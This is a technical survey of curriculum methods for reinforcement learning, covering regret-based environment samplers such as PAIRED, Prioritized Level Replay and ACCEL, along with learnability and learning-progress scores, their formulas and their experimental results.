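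If walls surround the goal of a maze, every policy earns 0, so the regret is 0 and a sampler that maximizes regret gains nothing by building such a maze. This holds only if all policies do equally badly there. If the reward function penalizes attempts, for example for using energy or falling, the best policy in an impossible environment is to stand still, and an agent that tries anyway has positive regret. Checking what a policy that does nothing would earn in impossible environments therefore helps show whether regret will filter them out.

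Dennis and colleagues prove a more general guarantee. Suppose every outcome is either a success or a failure, and the gap in return between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of returns within either group. If some single policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible, then every minimax-regret policy does too.

The reward in their own maze experiments doesn't meet this condition. An agent that reaches the goal after M of the T allowed steps earns 1 − 0.9 × M/T, and one that fails earns 0. Successes range from 0.1 to almost 1, a spread of 0.9, but the gap between the slowest success and failure is only 0.1. A slow success in an easy maze can then have higher regret than a failure in a long one. Leaving discounting aside, a time penalty of at most 0.4 would satisfy the condition, since the gap would be at least 0.6 and the spread at most 0.4.

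### PAIRED: estimating regret with a second agent

The best achievable return is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues estimate it by training a second agent alongside the first. Their method, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), has three players: the agent (the protagonist), the second agent (the antagonist) and a sampler that is itself a neural network. Each round of training has four steps:

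1. The sampler builds an environment.
2. Both agents play several episodes in it.
3. The training procedure estimates regret as the second agent's highest return minus the agent's average return.
4. The sampler updates to increase this estimate. The agents update on the regret, with opposite signs, or on the ordinary reward of the task.

The second agent's highest return approximates the best achievable return better than its average return does. Suppose both agents solve a maze half the time and a perfect policy would always solve it. The true regret is 0.5, but the difference between the agents' average returns is zero. If the second agent plays four episodes, its expected highest return is 0.94, which gives a regret estimate of 0.44.

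If neither agent can solve an environment, the estimate is zero, so the sampler has to choose environments the second agent can solve. A bonus for speed also favours easy environments, because the second agent earns more in a short maze than in a long one. The sampler therefore does best with the easiest maze that the second agent solves and the agent fails. Once the agent learns to solve that maze, the sampler has to find a harder one, which produces a curriculum.

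Dennis and colleagues prove that the agent follows a minimax-regret policy at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. They also assume that the sampler and the second agent could not do better by changing their strategies together. The two then act as one player whose interests are exactly opposed to the agent's, so the standard theorem for two-player zero-sum games applies.

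Without this coordination, the proof guarantees only that the agent does at least as well as the second agent in every environment, and the second agent may be weak. For example, the sampler might build only empty rooms, which both agents cross perfectly, while neither agent can solve a labyrinth. The sampler gains nothing from building a labyrinth, because both agents would fail there, and the second agent gains nothing from learning to solve labyrinths, because it never sees one. This is therefore an equilibrium in which neither agent learns to solve labyrinths.

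In the maze experiments, the sampler saw a grid with 169 free tiles and placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 wall blocks. The agents saw only a five-by-five area. Dennis and colleagues trained five agents per method and gave each one ten attempts at mazes that a person had designed:

| Sampler | Success in "Labyrinth" | Success in "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Return-minimizing adversary | 10% | 0% |
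| Uniform sampling | 0% | 0% |

The return-minimizing adversary had the same design as the PAIRED sampler but no second agent. Each percentage comes from 50 attempts (18% is nine successes), so the exact rates are uncertain, though the ranking is believable.

The way the sampler builds a maze also mattered. Another version went through the grid tile by tile, choosing whether to place the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing on each. The mazes that agents solved then had an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 for the standard version. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the untrained tile-by-tile sampler produced mostly impossible mazes. Both agents fail on an impossible maze, so its estimated regret is zero. This steers a trained sampler away from such mazes, but it can prevent an untrained one from learning because it gives no information about how to improve. Before training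 a sampler like this, it is worth checking how many of its random mazes are solvable.

### Why the learned sampler is hard to train

The sampler in PAIRED is hard to train. It makes dozens of decisions before it receives a single reward, so it is difficult to determine how much each wall contributed to that reward. The reward also depends on two agents that keep changing. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied two failures that result from these difficulties.

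In the first, the sampler settles on a narrow set of designs early in training. Its mazes became sparser over time, and the agents trained on them did badly in dense ones. Mediratta and colleagues gave both the sampler and the agents an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping their choice of actions random.

In the second case, the agent falls behind the second agent and never catches up. This happened in a car-racing simulator, where the sampler found simple tracks that the second agent could drive and the agent could not. These tracks gave high estimated regret, so training did not push the sampler to change them. After five million steps the agent still couldn't drive a simple round track, although the second agent had learned to do so with the same algorithm on the same tracks. To remedy this, the researchers used behavioural cloning, which adds a term to the agent's training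 loss that pulls its action probabilities towards those of the second agent.

They tested the changes on 12 mazes after training with a budget of 25 wall blocks, with five training runs per method:

| Method | Mean success rate |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.24 |
| PAIRED with cloning | 0.18 |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus | 0.45 |
| PAIRED with both | 0.59 |
| Robust Prioritized Level Replay | 0.64 |

The two changes together more than doubled the success rate, but cloning alone did not help. The best combination depended on the task. With up to 60 blocks, the entropy bonus worked best without cloning. In car racing, the best version used the bonus and made each agent imitate the other. It beat robust Prioritized Level Replay. PAIRED can therefore be competitive, but it may need separate tuning for each task. By contrast, the method in the last row of the table has no sampler network to train.

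### Prioritized Level Replay

Prioritized Level Replay, introduced by Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel in 2021, takes environments from a random generator and learns only which ones to reuse. It keeps a buffer of environments, each scored by how much the agent could still learn there. With a fixed probability, the replay rate, the next episode uses an environment from the buffer. Otherwise the generator draws a new one, which enters the buffer if its score is high enough. After each episode, the method updates the score of the environment the agent just played.

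The sampler uses the rank of each score and not the score itself, so that a few extreme values, or a general drift during training, do not distort the choice. The environment with the highest score has rank 1. The probability of choosing environment i is

P_score(i) = (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/β)

The temperature β sets how heavily sampling is weighted toward the top of the list. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* reports a buffer of 50,000 environments with β = 1. At those settings, the top 100 environments receive about 46% of the draws. At β = 0.3, which the researchers also tried, the top environment alone would receive about 87%.

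Scores also go out of date. The agent that produced an old score may have been much weaker than the present one, and the sampler only finds out by returning to that environment. The method therefore gives some probability to environments it has not used for a long time:

P_stale(i) = (c − cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − cⱼ)

P_replay(i) = (1 − ρ) P_score(i) + ρ P_stale(i)

Here c is the number of episodes so far and cᵢ is the value of c when environment i was last used. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* sets ρ to 0.1, so a tenth of the replay probability depends only on age.

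The original method trains the agent on both new and replayed environments, and scores them by the average size of the error in the agent's predictions of its own return. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, replaced this score with an estimate of regret and stopped training on new environments. In this robust variant, the agent still plays an episode in each new environment, but only to score it.

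The second change came from a theoretical analysis. Jiang and colleagues treat the method as a game in which the agent faces two samplers, one that maximizes regret (with probability p) and one that draws at random (with probability 1 − p). If all expected returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺, then at equilibrium the agent's worst-case regret is within

2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

of the best possible. With returns between 0 and 1 and a replay rate of 0.5, this bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1 anyway. At a replay rate of 0.9 it is 0.2. If the agent trains only on replayed environments, the random sampler drops out of the training game and the bound is zero. As with PAIRED, the result assumes that training reaches an equilibrium. It also assumes that the sampler maximizes true regret.

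In a car-racing simulator, Jiang and colleagues trained agents for five million steps on random tracks and tested them on copies of 20 Formula One circuits. The robust variant did significantly better than the original with a replay rate of 0.5, although it trained on half as much data. PAIRED did worse than uniform sampling, which was a stronger baseline than in the mazes because random tracks already contained some of the hairpin bends found on the real circuits.

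In the mazes, both replay methods outperformed PAIRED well before 250 million steps, even though the PAIRED agents in that comparison had trained for three billion. Choosing among random mazes thus worked better than learning to design them. Jiang and colleagues also combined replay with a PAIRED generator, which improved on PAIRED in both domains but did worse than replay with a random generator.

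### ACCEL: editing environments that were hard

A random generator rarely produces a complicated maze, and replay can only select from mazes the generator has produced. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, addressed this with ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which adds an editing step to robust Prioritized Level Replay. After the agent trains on a replayed environment, ACCEL makes a few random changes to it, such as adding or removing a wall. The agent then plays the edited version without training on it, and ACCEL adds that version to the buffer if its estimated regret is high enough.

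In the maze experiments, ACCEL started from empty rooms, so all the complexity came from edits that accumulated over many rounds. The method assumes that regret changes smoothly, so that an environment a few edits away from a hard but solvable one is often hard and solvable too. This is plausible for friction, where a small change usually has a small effect, but less certain for mazes, where one block can close the only route to the goal. The scoring episode is meant to catch such cases.

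Parker-Holder and colleagues tested the agents on random mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, far larger than those in training. ACCEL agents solved 53% of them, Prioritized Level Replay agents solved 25%, and agents trained with the other methods solved almost none. A second test used a two-legged walker on terrain with eight parameters, such as the height of stumps and the width of gaps. ACCEL reached almost 75% of the best possible score, nearly three times the result of Prioritized Level Replay. On terrain extreme in three respects at once, ACCEL succeeded only 12% of the time and Prioritized Level Replay 1%. When the researchers removed parts of the method, they found that starting from simple environments mattered more for the walker than for the mazes.

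Parker-Holder and colleagues measured training in policy updates rather than simulator steps. In the mazes, ACCEL, Prioritized Level Replay and uniform sampling each had 20,000 updates, while PAIRED had about 30,000. ACCEL needed fewer updates than PAIRED but more simulator steps, because it runs many episodes only to produce scores. Mediratta and colleagues reported figures that put ACCEL's 20,000 updates at about 400 million steps and PAIRED's 30,000 at about 250 million, so ACCEL used 2.4 times as many steps per update. Counting updates is fair if they take most of the compute, but it favors ACCEL over PAIRED if the simulator is slow. ACCEL and Prioritized Level Replay often used similar numbers of steps.

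*Beyond Fixed Tasks* applied both methods to its pairs of room layouts and tasks, and measured how the number of edits affects the result. Compared with the standard 7 to 10 edits at a time, performance was about 15% lower with three edits and about 40% lower with one, but almost the same with 20. Very small changes may leave a problem practically unchanged, so it is safer to test the number of edits than to assume a few are enough.

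In the same study, the regret score was mainly useful as a filter for impossible problems. When the researchers drew layouts and tasks independently, few pairs were solvable. Agents trained with uniform sampling learned to solve almost nothing, while both regret-based methods did well, and the share of solvable problems in their buffers rose to nearly 100% during training. When the researchers drew each task to suit its layout, uniform sampling matched the regret-based methods, with a success rate of about 92%.

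### Two ways to estimate regret without a second agent

Replay methods need to score thousands of environments, and training a second agent to do this takes a lot of compute. Jiang and colleagues describe two estimates that need less. Both use the value network, which predicts the return from the current state, V(s), and is already part of most training algorithms.

Positive value loss measures how often, and by how much, an episode went better than the network predicted:

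(1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)^(k−t) δₖ , 0 )

The episode has T steps. The surprise at step k is δₖ = rₖ + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ), which is positive if the reward and the new state are better than the network predicted. The inner sum adds the surprises from step t onwards, and the factor λ, between 0 and 1, gives later ones less weight. Taking the maximum with zero replaces any negative sum with zero.

Maximum Monte Carlo compares the prediction with the best return the agent has ever had in that environment, R_max:

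(1/T) Σₜ ( R_max − V(sₜ) )

For tasks that give rewards throughout the episode, Jiang and colleagues use only the first state, R_max − V(s₀).

The biases of positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo are easiest to see in an idealized task with a single decision, a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a value network that predicts the success rate p exactly. Positive value loss counts a success as 1 − p, the amount by which the return exceeds the prediction, and a failure as 0. Successes happen with probability p, so the expected positive value loss is p(1 − p), which is also the formula for learnability. Maximum Monte Carlo gives 1 − p once the agent has succeeded at least once, which equals the true regret if a perfect policy always succeeds.

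| Environment | Success rate | True regret | Positive value loss | Maximum Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable, but not yet solved | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved one time in twenty | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Pure coin toss | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Positive value loss depends on what the current agent can do. It is low where the agent almost always fails, even though regret there is close to its maximum. Maximum Monte Carlo removes part of this bias, because a single lucky success permanently raises R_max, but that success may not be repeatable. In the coin toss, no policy can win more than half the time, so the true regret is zero, yet the estimate stays at 0.5 however long the agent trains. Neither estimate can distinguish an impossible environment from a solvable one the agent has never solved.

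Maximum Monte Carlo can also favour long environments. In the version that *Beyond Fixed Tasks* uses, R_max is the undiscounted return, while the value network predicts discounted returns. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the goal, a maze that needs 50 steps would score about 0.2 even for a perfect agent with perfect predictions, and a shorter maze would score less. Using discounted returns for both terms would remove this effect.

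In practice the value network is often wrong, which adds errors absent from the idealized case. Rutherford and colleagues found that both estimates follow the agent's success rate more closely than its regret. They can still be useful. In November 2025, *Beyond Fixed Tasks* reported that maximum Monte Carlo produced clearly better agents than positive value loss. This held for both Prioritized Level Replay and ACCEL, and for both ways of generating problems, though the researchers caution that positive value loss may need its own tuning. Mediratta and colleagues had earlier found that, in mazes, ACCEL with positive value loss did better than a similar method that used the difference between two agents' returns. On this limited evidence, maximum Monte Carlo is the best of the three to try first, at least where outcomes depend little on chance.

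### Does training reach the equilibrium?

The guarantees for PAIRED, robust Prioritized Level Replay and ACCEL describe an equilibrium, but none shows that training reaches it. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) argues that PAIRED probably does not reach one. PAIRED's proof treats the game as a choice among a finite set of policies, for which the theorem on zero-sum games holds. In practice, gradient steps change the weights of several neural networks at once, and the theorem does not apply.

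Their alternative replaces the sampler's network with a list of probabilities. Take N fixed environments and let yᵢ be the probability of training on environment i. The agent, with network weights x, and the sampler then play

min over x, max over y of [ Σᵢ yᵢ sᵢ(x) + αH(y) ]

where sᵢ(x) is the agent's regret in environment i and H(y) is the entropy of the probabilities, which is largest when they are all equal. Without the entropy term, the sampler would put all its probability on the single environment with the most regret. With it, the best choice for a given agent is to make yᵢ proportional to exp(sᵢ/α). For two environments with regrets of 0.9 and 0.1, the sampler prefers the first by about 2 to 1 at α = 1, and by about 55 to 1 at α = 0.2.

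The entropy term also gives the sampler's objective a single peak, which makes a convergence proof possible. Monette and colleagues show that if the sampler learns much faster than the agent, the policy is approximately stationary at some point in training. At that point, no small change to the network would noticeably reduce the worst-case regret, as softened by the entropy term. This is the first convergence guarantee in this line of work, but it is limited because a stationary policy can still have high regret and may appear in the middle of training rather than at the end.

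The proof requires a fixed list of environments, a minimum probability for each environment and for each of the agent's actions, and a score that is exactly opposed to the agent's return, such as true regret. The version that Monette and colleagues recommend in practice has no guarantee either, because it usually replaces low-scoring environments with new ones during training, uses a standard training algorithm that the proof does not cover, and allows other scores.

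In small mazes, a program can compute the best achievable return, so the researchers could use true regret instead of an estimate. They measured robustness by conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average success rate over a given percentage of solvable test mazes, taking those with the lowest success rates. In experiments with ten training runs per method, the new method with true regret clearly beat all the others on this measure, including the same method with learnability as its score. Regret can therefore be a very good score when it is available, and poor estimates may explain some of the disappointing results of regret-based samplers. Minimax regret has a separate weakness, though, because training can stagnate when the agent cannot reduce the largest regret.

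On a harder set of grid tasks, where true regret was not available, the order reversed. The method improved considerably on earlier ones only when it used learnability, not positive value loss.

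## Scoring environments by learning progress or partial success

An agent that always fails in an environment has no success to reinforce, so it can learn nothing by practising there even if it has much to gain. In *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) compared several samplers on two tasks that reward only success: steering a point through a gate to a goal, and solving small grid puzzles. The Hard sampler favoured the environments with the lowest success rates. After a million training steps, its agents succeeded about 1% of the time on both tasks, while agents trained with uniform sampling succeeded 36% and 64% of the time, respectively.

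Hard, an extreme version of the idea, drew each environment with probability proportional to exp(β(1 − p)), where p is the agent's success rate there. At β = 20, in the middle of the range that worked for the researchers' own method, this rule is about 22,000 times as likely to draw an environment the agent never solves as one it solves half the time, so the agent practises almost entirely on environments it never solves.

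A milder version can work when every environment is solvable. In a robot-navigation simulator, Rutherford and colleagues trained agents on a mixture of random solvable environments and the solvable environments with the largest 1 − p. These agents did as well as those trained with the researchers' own method. The same score worked badly when the sampler could also draw unsolvable environments. In most applications nobody knows in advance which environments are solvable, so a useful score has to stay low where the agent makes no progress.

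### The slope of recent scores

Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning (Matiisen et al.) measures improvement directly. Each time the sampler chooses a task from its list, its reward is the agent's new score on that task minus the score from the last time it chose that task. If a task's scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.7, the rewards are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5. They add up to 0.6, the difference between the last score and the first. A sampler that maximizes its total reward therefore maximizes the sum of the agent's final scores.

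Single scores are noisy, so the researchers tried four ways to estimate progress:

- The Online version keeps a moving average Q of each task's rewards, updated as Q ← αr + (1 − α)Q.
- The Naive version trains on a task several times in a row and fits a straight line to the scores. The slope is the reward.
- The Window version fits the line to the most recent scores for each task, whenever they occurred, so it does not have to repeat a task that is going nowhere.
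- The Sampling version stores recent rewards for each task, draws one at random from each store, and picks the task with the largest draw.

The first three usually pick the task with the most estimated progress but sometimes explore others. The fourth also explores, but has no separate setting to control exploration.

All four can use the absolute value of the estimate, which helps against forgetting. Suppose an agent has mastered corridors, but its score there begins to fall while it trains on mazes. A sampler that favoured the largest positive slope would avoid corridors just when the agent needed to practise there again. A sampler that used the absolute value would return to corridors, because a steep fall has a large absolute value, but it would still have to visit them occasionally to detect the fall. In an experiment on adding long numbers, using the absolute value improved almost every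 version.

Matiisen and colleagues also trained agents in the video game Minecraft on five stages, from a single room to four rooms separated by walls and lava. Agents that trained only on the last stage made no progress, and agents that trained on a uniform mix improved slowly. The Window sampler did about as well as a hand-tuned schedule. However, the researchers ran each method only three times, and someone had to supply suitable intermediate stages. The sampler did not need to be given their order, which saves work when the order is unclear.

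### Progress when no setting comes up twice

With continuous parameters such as friction, the agent almost never meets exactly the same environment again, so there is no previous score to subtract. Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, compare each episode with its nearest neighbour instead. Their method is ALP-GMM, short for absolute learning progress with a Gaussian mixture model:

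1. Play 250 episodes with uniformly random parameters.
2. After every episode, here and later, find the earlier episode with the closest parameter values and record the absolute learning progress, |r_new − r_old|, where the two r's are the episodes' returns.
3. Fit mixtures of 2 to 10 Gaussians, which are bell-shaped clusters, to the last 250 records. Each record consists of the parameter values and the progress. Keep the mixture that best balances fit against complexity.
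4. For the next 250 episodes, draw uniformly random parameters 20% of the time. Otherwise, choose a Gaussian with probability proportional to its average progress and draw the parameters from it.
5. Go back to step 3.

The random draws let the sampler find regions where the agent has only just begun to improve. The clusters use recent data, but the neighbour search covers the whole history, so the sampler can also detect improvement too slow to show up within 250 episodes.

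The comparison makes sense only if the neighbour is close enough. With many parameters, even the nearest earlier episode may have used a quite different environment, so the difference in returns partly reflects the environments rather than changes in the agent. The distance also depends on the parameters' units, so it is sensible to put them all on a common scale first.

Taking the absolute value of each single difference also counts noise as progress. Suppose returns are 0 or 1 and the agent's success rate in some region has stayed at p. Two episodes then have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p), so when p is 0.5, the average recorded progress is 0.5 even though the agent is not improving. If the success rate had risen from 0.25 to 0.75, the average would be only slightly higher, at 0.625. Averaging the signed differences before taking the absolute value would give 0 and 0.5 in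 these two cases. The moving average in Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning does this, which cancels much of the noise. On tasks with yes-or-no outcomes, ALP-GMM would largely be selecting for partial success.

### Walkers on terrain they cannot cross

Portelas and colleagues tested their sampler, ALP-GMM, on a simulated two-legged walker that has to cross a track of stumps. The parameters were the stumps' average height and the spacing between them. They compared ALP-GMM with uniform sampling and two methods based on earlier work, RIAC and Covar-GMM, which also choose regions by learning progress. They trained 32 agents per method for 20 million steps and measured the share of 50 test tracks on which the return exceeded 230, a threshold for reasonably efficient walking.

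To increase the share of unlearnable environments, they raised the maximum stump height in training from 3 to 4 and then to 5, but kept the test tracks the same. With a maximum of 5, 40% of uniformly sampled heights exceed the original maximum.

| Sampler | Heights 0–3 | Heights 0–4 | Heights 0–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALP-GMM | 39.6% | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Covar-GMM | 33.3% | 27.6% | 24.1% |
| RIAC | 32.1% | 23.2% | 20.5% |
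| Uniform sampling | 18.2% | 17.4% | 12.6% |

ALP-GMM lost about an eighth of its performance over the widest range, while the other methods lost between a quarter and just over a third. A progress score should limit this loss, because a walker that can't get over the stumps keeps getting similar low returns and so shows little progress on them.

Portelas and colleagues call ALP-GMM robust partly because its decline from 39.6% to 34.3% was not statistically significant. But given the spread between runs, the true loss could be anywhere from nothing to about 12 percentage points, so the result does not rule out a real decline. There is stronger evidence that ALP-GMM stayed ahead of all the other methods, since its lead was significant on both of the wider ranges.

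Covar-GMM ignores declines in performance and measures progress only within the latest 250 episodes, and either difference could explain why it did worse. In a simplified test without a real agent, where skills never declined, Covar-GMM usually did better. This fits the idea that detecting forgetting helps on the walker, but does not prove it.

The walker's body also affected how much the sampler mattered. With legs half as long, most tracks were impossible. ALP-GMM agents mastered 14.9% of the test tracks, while agents trained on a hand-made schedule that moved gradually from easy to hard tracks mastered more than 20%. With a larger, four-legged body, nearly every track was learnable, and uniform sampling and the progress-based methods all reached almost 100%. The hand-made schedule did worst there because it ended on the hardest tracks and the agents forgot the easier ones.

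A harder terrain had 12 parameters, two of which changed only its colour. After 80 million steps, ALP-GMM agents had mastered 80% of the test tracks, compared with 68% for the hand-made schedule, and every progress-based method beat uniform sampling. An adaptive sampler thus seems most useful when much of the parameter range is too hard for the agent at first and nobody knows which part is easy.

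### Success some of the time

Measuring learning progress requires measurements at two times. A simpler approach uses only the current success rate and selects environments where the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, applied it to simulated robots that had to reach many positions. They trained on "goals of intermediate difficulty", those the robot had reached in 10% to 90% of its attempts during the latest round of training. The lower limit excludes goals that give the robot too little reward to learn from, and the upper limit excludes goals it has already mastered, which it might otherwise keep practising. Any lower limit up to 25% and any upper limit from 75% gave about the same result.

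Learnability, p(1 − p), replaces the two limits on success rate with a continuous score. The factor p is the probability that the agent completes an episode successfully and can learn from it, and 1 − p is how much its success rate could still rise. The score peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to 0.09 at p = 0.1 or 0.9, the limits that Florensa and colleagues used.

The same expression is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. Count success as 1 and failure as 0, so that the average is p. A success lies 1 − p from the average and happens with probability p, while a failure lies p from it and happens with probability 1 − p. The average squared distance is

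p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Variance alone does not show whether the agent can improve. The factor 1 − p measures the room for improvement only if a perfect agent would always succeed, and Florensa and colleagues explicitly assume that any reachable goal can be reached reliably. Portelas and colleagues object that intermediate difficulty does not guarantee progress, because a sampler could keep choosing goals on which the agent's success rate is stuck at an intermediate level. The simplest example is predicting a fair coin toss, where learnability stays at 0.25 however long the agent trains.

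### When p(1 − p) measures learning

Tzannetos and colleagues derive the score from a learning rule. In their model, each task is a single choice between two actions. The right action succeeds with probability p*, the best achievable success rate, and the wrong one never succeeds. If the agent picks the right action with probability q, its success rate is p = q · p*.

The agent learns by REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that changes the policy in proportion to the return. A failure has a return of 0 and changes nothing. A success raises the weight of the right action by η(1 − q) and lowers the weight of the other by the same amount, where η is the step size. Each success therefore moves the weights closer to their ideal values by 2η(1 − q) in total. Since successes happen with probability p, the expected progress is

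p × 2η(1 − q) = 2ηp(1 − p/p*)

If p* = 1, this is 2ηp(1 − p), which is proportional to learnability. The model makes the simplifying assumptions that practice on one task has no effect on any other, each episode is a single step, and the sampler looks only one update ahead. In real training, practice that barely improves the agent in one environment may still prepare it for a harder one.

A second model in the same paper shows which assumption matters most. Here each episode closes part of the gap between p and p*. A success closes a fraction a of it, and a failure closes a smaller fraction b. The expected progress is

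[ap + b(1 − p)] × (p* − p)

With a = 1 and b = 0, this becomes p(p* − p), the general form of the score that Tzannetos and colleagues propose. If the agent learned as much from failures as from successes, the first factor would be constant and the environment with the largest regret would be the best choice. With p* = 1, the score peaks at p = 0.5 when b = 0, at p = 1/3 when b = a/4, and at p = 0 once b reaches a/2.

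The choice between regret and learnability therefore depends on how much the agent learns when it fails. In a maze with a reward only at the goal, the agent learns very little from a failure. A walker that earns reward for every metre it travels can learn from an episode that ends in a fall, so harder environments may be worth more practice than p(1 − p) implies.

In practice p* is unknown, and Tzannetos and colleagues set it to 1 everywhere. They note that this can go wrong when the best achievable success rates are below 0.5. If the true p* is 0.4, for example, a fully mastered environment scores 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and a half-learned one scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the sampler favors the environment where the agent has nothing left to learn.

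Estimating p can also take more steps than the training itself. On the point-and-gate task, agents trained with this score succeeded 84% of the time after a million training steps, but the sampler used more than 16 million further steps to measure success rates. A version that took p from the agent's value network needed no extra steps and reached 71%, about twice the 36% of uniform sampling. On the grid puzzles, the version that measured success rates reached 76% and the value-network version 71%, against 64% for uniform sampling.

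### Do regret estimates find partial success?

Rutherford and colleagues checked whether the two common estimates of regret, maximum Monte Carlo and positive value loss, pick out environments the agent solves only some of the time. In their navigation simulator, a robot finds its way using distance readings. They ran the best agent that Prioritized Level Replay had produced there in random environments and collected 2,500 of them, 250 from each of ten success-rate bins between 0 and 1. Then they ran the agent in these environments again and compared the scores.

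Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability but correlated slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that environments the agent had already mastered often scored as high as half-learned ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value network causes these problems, because it has to predict returns when the robot sees only part of its surroundings.

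Even a perfect measure of regret would show no correlation with learnability in this test, so the missing correlation is not in itself a fault in maximum Monte Carlo. In a solvable environment with yes-or-no outcomes and success rate p, regret is roughly 1 − p, which falls steadily as p rises, while learnability, p(1 − p), rises and then falls. Over evenly filled bins, the correlation between the two is zero. The estimate is at fault because it should have had a strong negative correlation with the success rate and did not.

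Positive value loss equals p(1 − p) on average when value predictions are accurate and the agent makes a single decision, so its weak correlation suggests that the predictions were poor. However, the test used one agent in one simulator, and a value network given more information about the agent's surroundings might do better.

### Sampling For Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues then dropped the value network and measured p directly. Their algorithm, Sampling For Learnability, alternates between scoring and training. With the default settings, it works as follows:

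1. Draw 5,000 random environments and run the current policy in each one for 2,000 steps, without training on the results.
2. Calculate the success rate p in each environment and put the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p) into a buffer.
3. Make 50 training updates. For each update, use 256 environments, half drawn uniformly from the buffer and half generated at random.
4. Discard the buffer and go back to step 1.

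The algorithm has no second agent or sampler network. It also doesn't use age-based replay, because it rebuilds the whole buffer before the scores are very old. Half of each batch is random, so the agent still gets some practice on environments outside the buffer. Agents trained this way outperformed agents trained with uniform sampling on the hardest test environments.

Each scoring phase takes 5,000 × 2,000 = 10 million steps. If every environment runs for 512 steps per update, as in the navigation experiments, the 50 training updates between scoring phases take about 6.6 million, so scoring takes more simulator steps than training. Rutherford and colleagues ran thousands of environments in parallel on graphics processors, where the extra steps took much less time than the policy updates. In two domains they also made fewer updates to match a rival method's total computing time. With a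 slow physics simulator, scoring could take most of the computing time, and it would make sense to score fewer environments or reuse training episodes.

Measuring each environment for a fixed number of steps also makes the scores slightly uneven, because environments with long episodes yield fewer of them. With n episodes, the estimate of p(1 − p) is on average (n − 1)/n of the true value, which is half at n = 2 and nine tenths at n = 10. Multiplying by n/(n − 1) removes this bias, which otherwise lowers scores most in environments where the agent tends to run out of time.

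The algorithm is limited to deterministic environments with yes-or-no outcomes. In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting position, the agent's results vary only because its actions do. Positive learnability means that the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so at least one sequence of actions must solve the environment. This no longer follows if chance affects the outcome. Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of returns instead when outcomes are graded, but that variance would also include luck. They add that random generation may fail in very large parameter spaces, where valid environments are rare.

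The score can also be misleading if the agent is not trying to succeed. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) used learnability to select environments that a language model had written for the survival game Craftax. The game gives frequent small rewards, for example for eating, and agents collected these instead of pursuing the new environment's goal. They therefore had low success rates, which made the environments look too hard. The researchers fixed this by adding a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's average return in the ordinary game.

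### Scoring an environment by the update it causes

*PACE* (Parameter Change Environment Design; Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measures learning by the change in the agent's network weights. It runs the agent in a new environment, calculates the training update that the experience would produce, and scores the environment by the size of that update. It then discards the update. High-scoring environments go into a buffer, and the sampler draws from it by rank and age, as in Prioritized Level Replay.

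The justification is a first-order approximation. Let J(θ) be the agent's expected return in one environment when its network has weights θ, and let g be the gradient of J, the direction in which the return rises fastest. A small change Δθ raises the return by about g · Δθ. If the update is a single step along the gradient, Δθ = αg, where α is the step size, then g = Δθ/α and

improvement ≈ g · Δθ = ‖Δθ‖² / α

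The right-hand side is the PACE score. Computing it requires no value predictions and no second round of episodes to check whether the agent has improved. Yuan and colleagues use the derivation to motivate the score, not to describe training exactly. Their updates make five passes over the data and cap the length of the gradient, so two environments with gradients of very different lengths can change the weights by similar amounts. An optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, would further weaken the link between the length of the gradient and the size of the change.

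In the maze experiments, the researchers trained ten agents per method for about 245 million steps and tested them on 12 mazes. PACE agents solved 83% on average, compared with 70% for Prioritized Level Replay, 65% for both its robust variant and ACCEL, and 60% for uniform sampling. In much larger mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, PACE agents succeeded 72% of the time, more often than agents trained with any other method. After about a billion steps in Craftax, PACE agents averaged a reward of 31.2. Uniform sampling came second with 27.7, ahead of all three replay methods.

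These gains are large, but the tests somewhat favour PACE because Yuan and colleagues tuned settings such as the buffer size on the same 12 mazes and 20 Craftax worlds that they used for the final results. The larger mazes are better evidence because they were not used for tuning. The researchers did not compare PACE with Sampling For Learnability, so it is unclear whether the size of an update is a better guide than a plain success rate.

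There is also a theoretical problem, because a noisy gradient can earn a high score without any learning. The agent never has the true gradient g, only an estimate from a limited number of episodes. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) describes such an estimate as a random quantity that equals the true gradient on average and whose variance shrinks in proportion to the batch size. With n independent episodes, the average squared length of the estimate is therefore

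‖g‖² + v/n

where v is the total variance of the gradient from one episode. The second term is positive even if g is zero.

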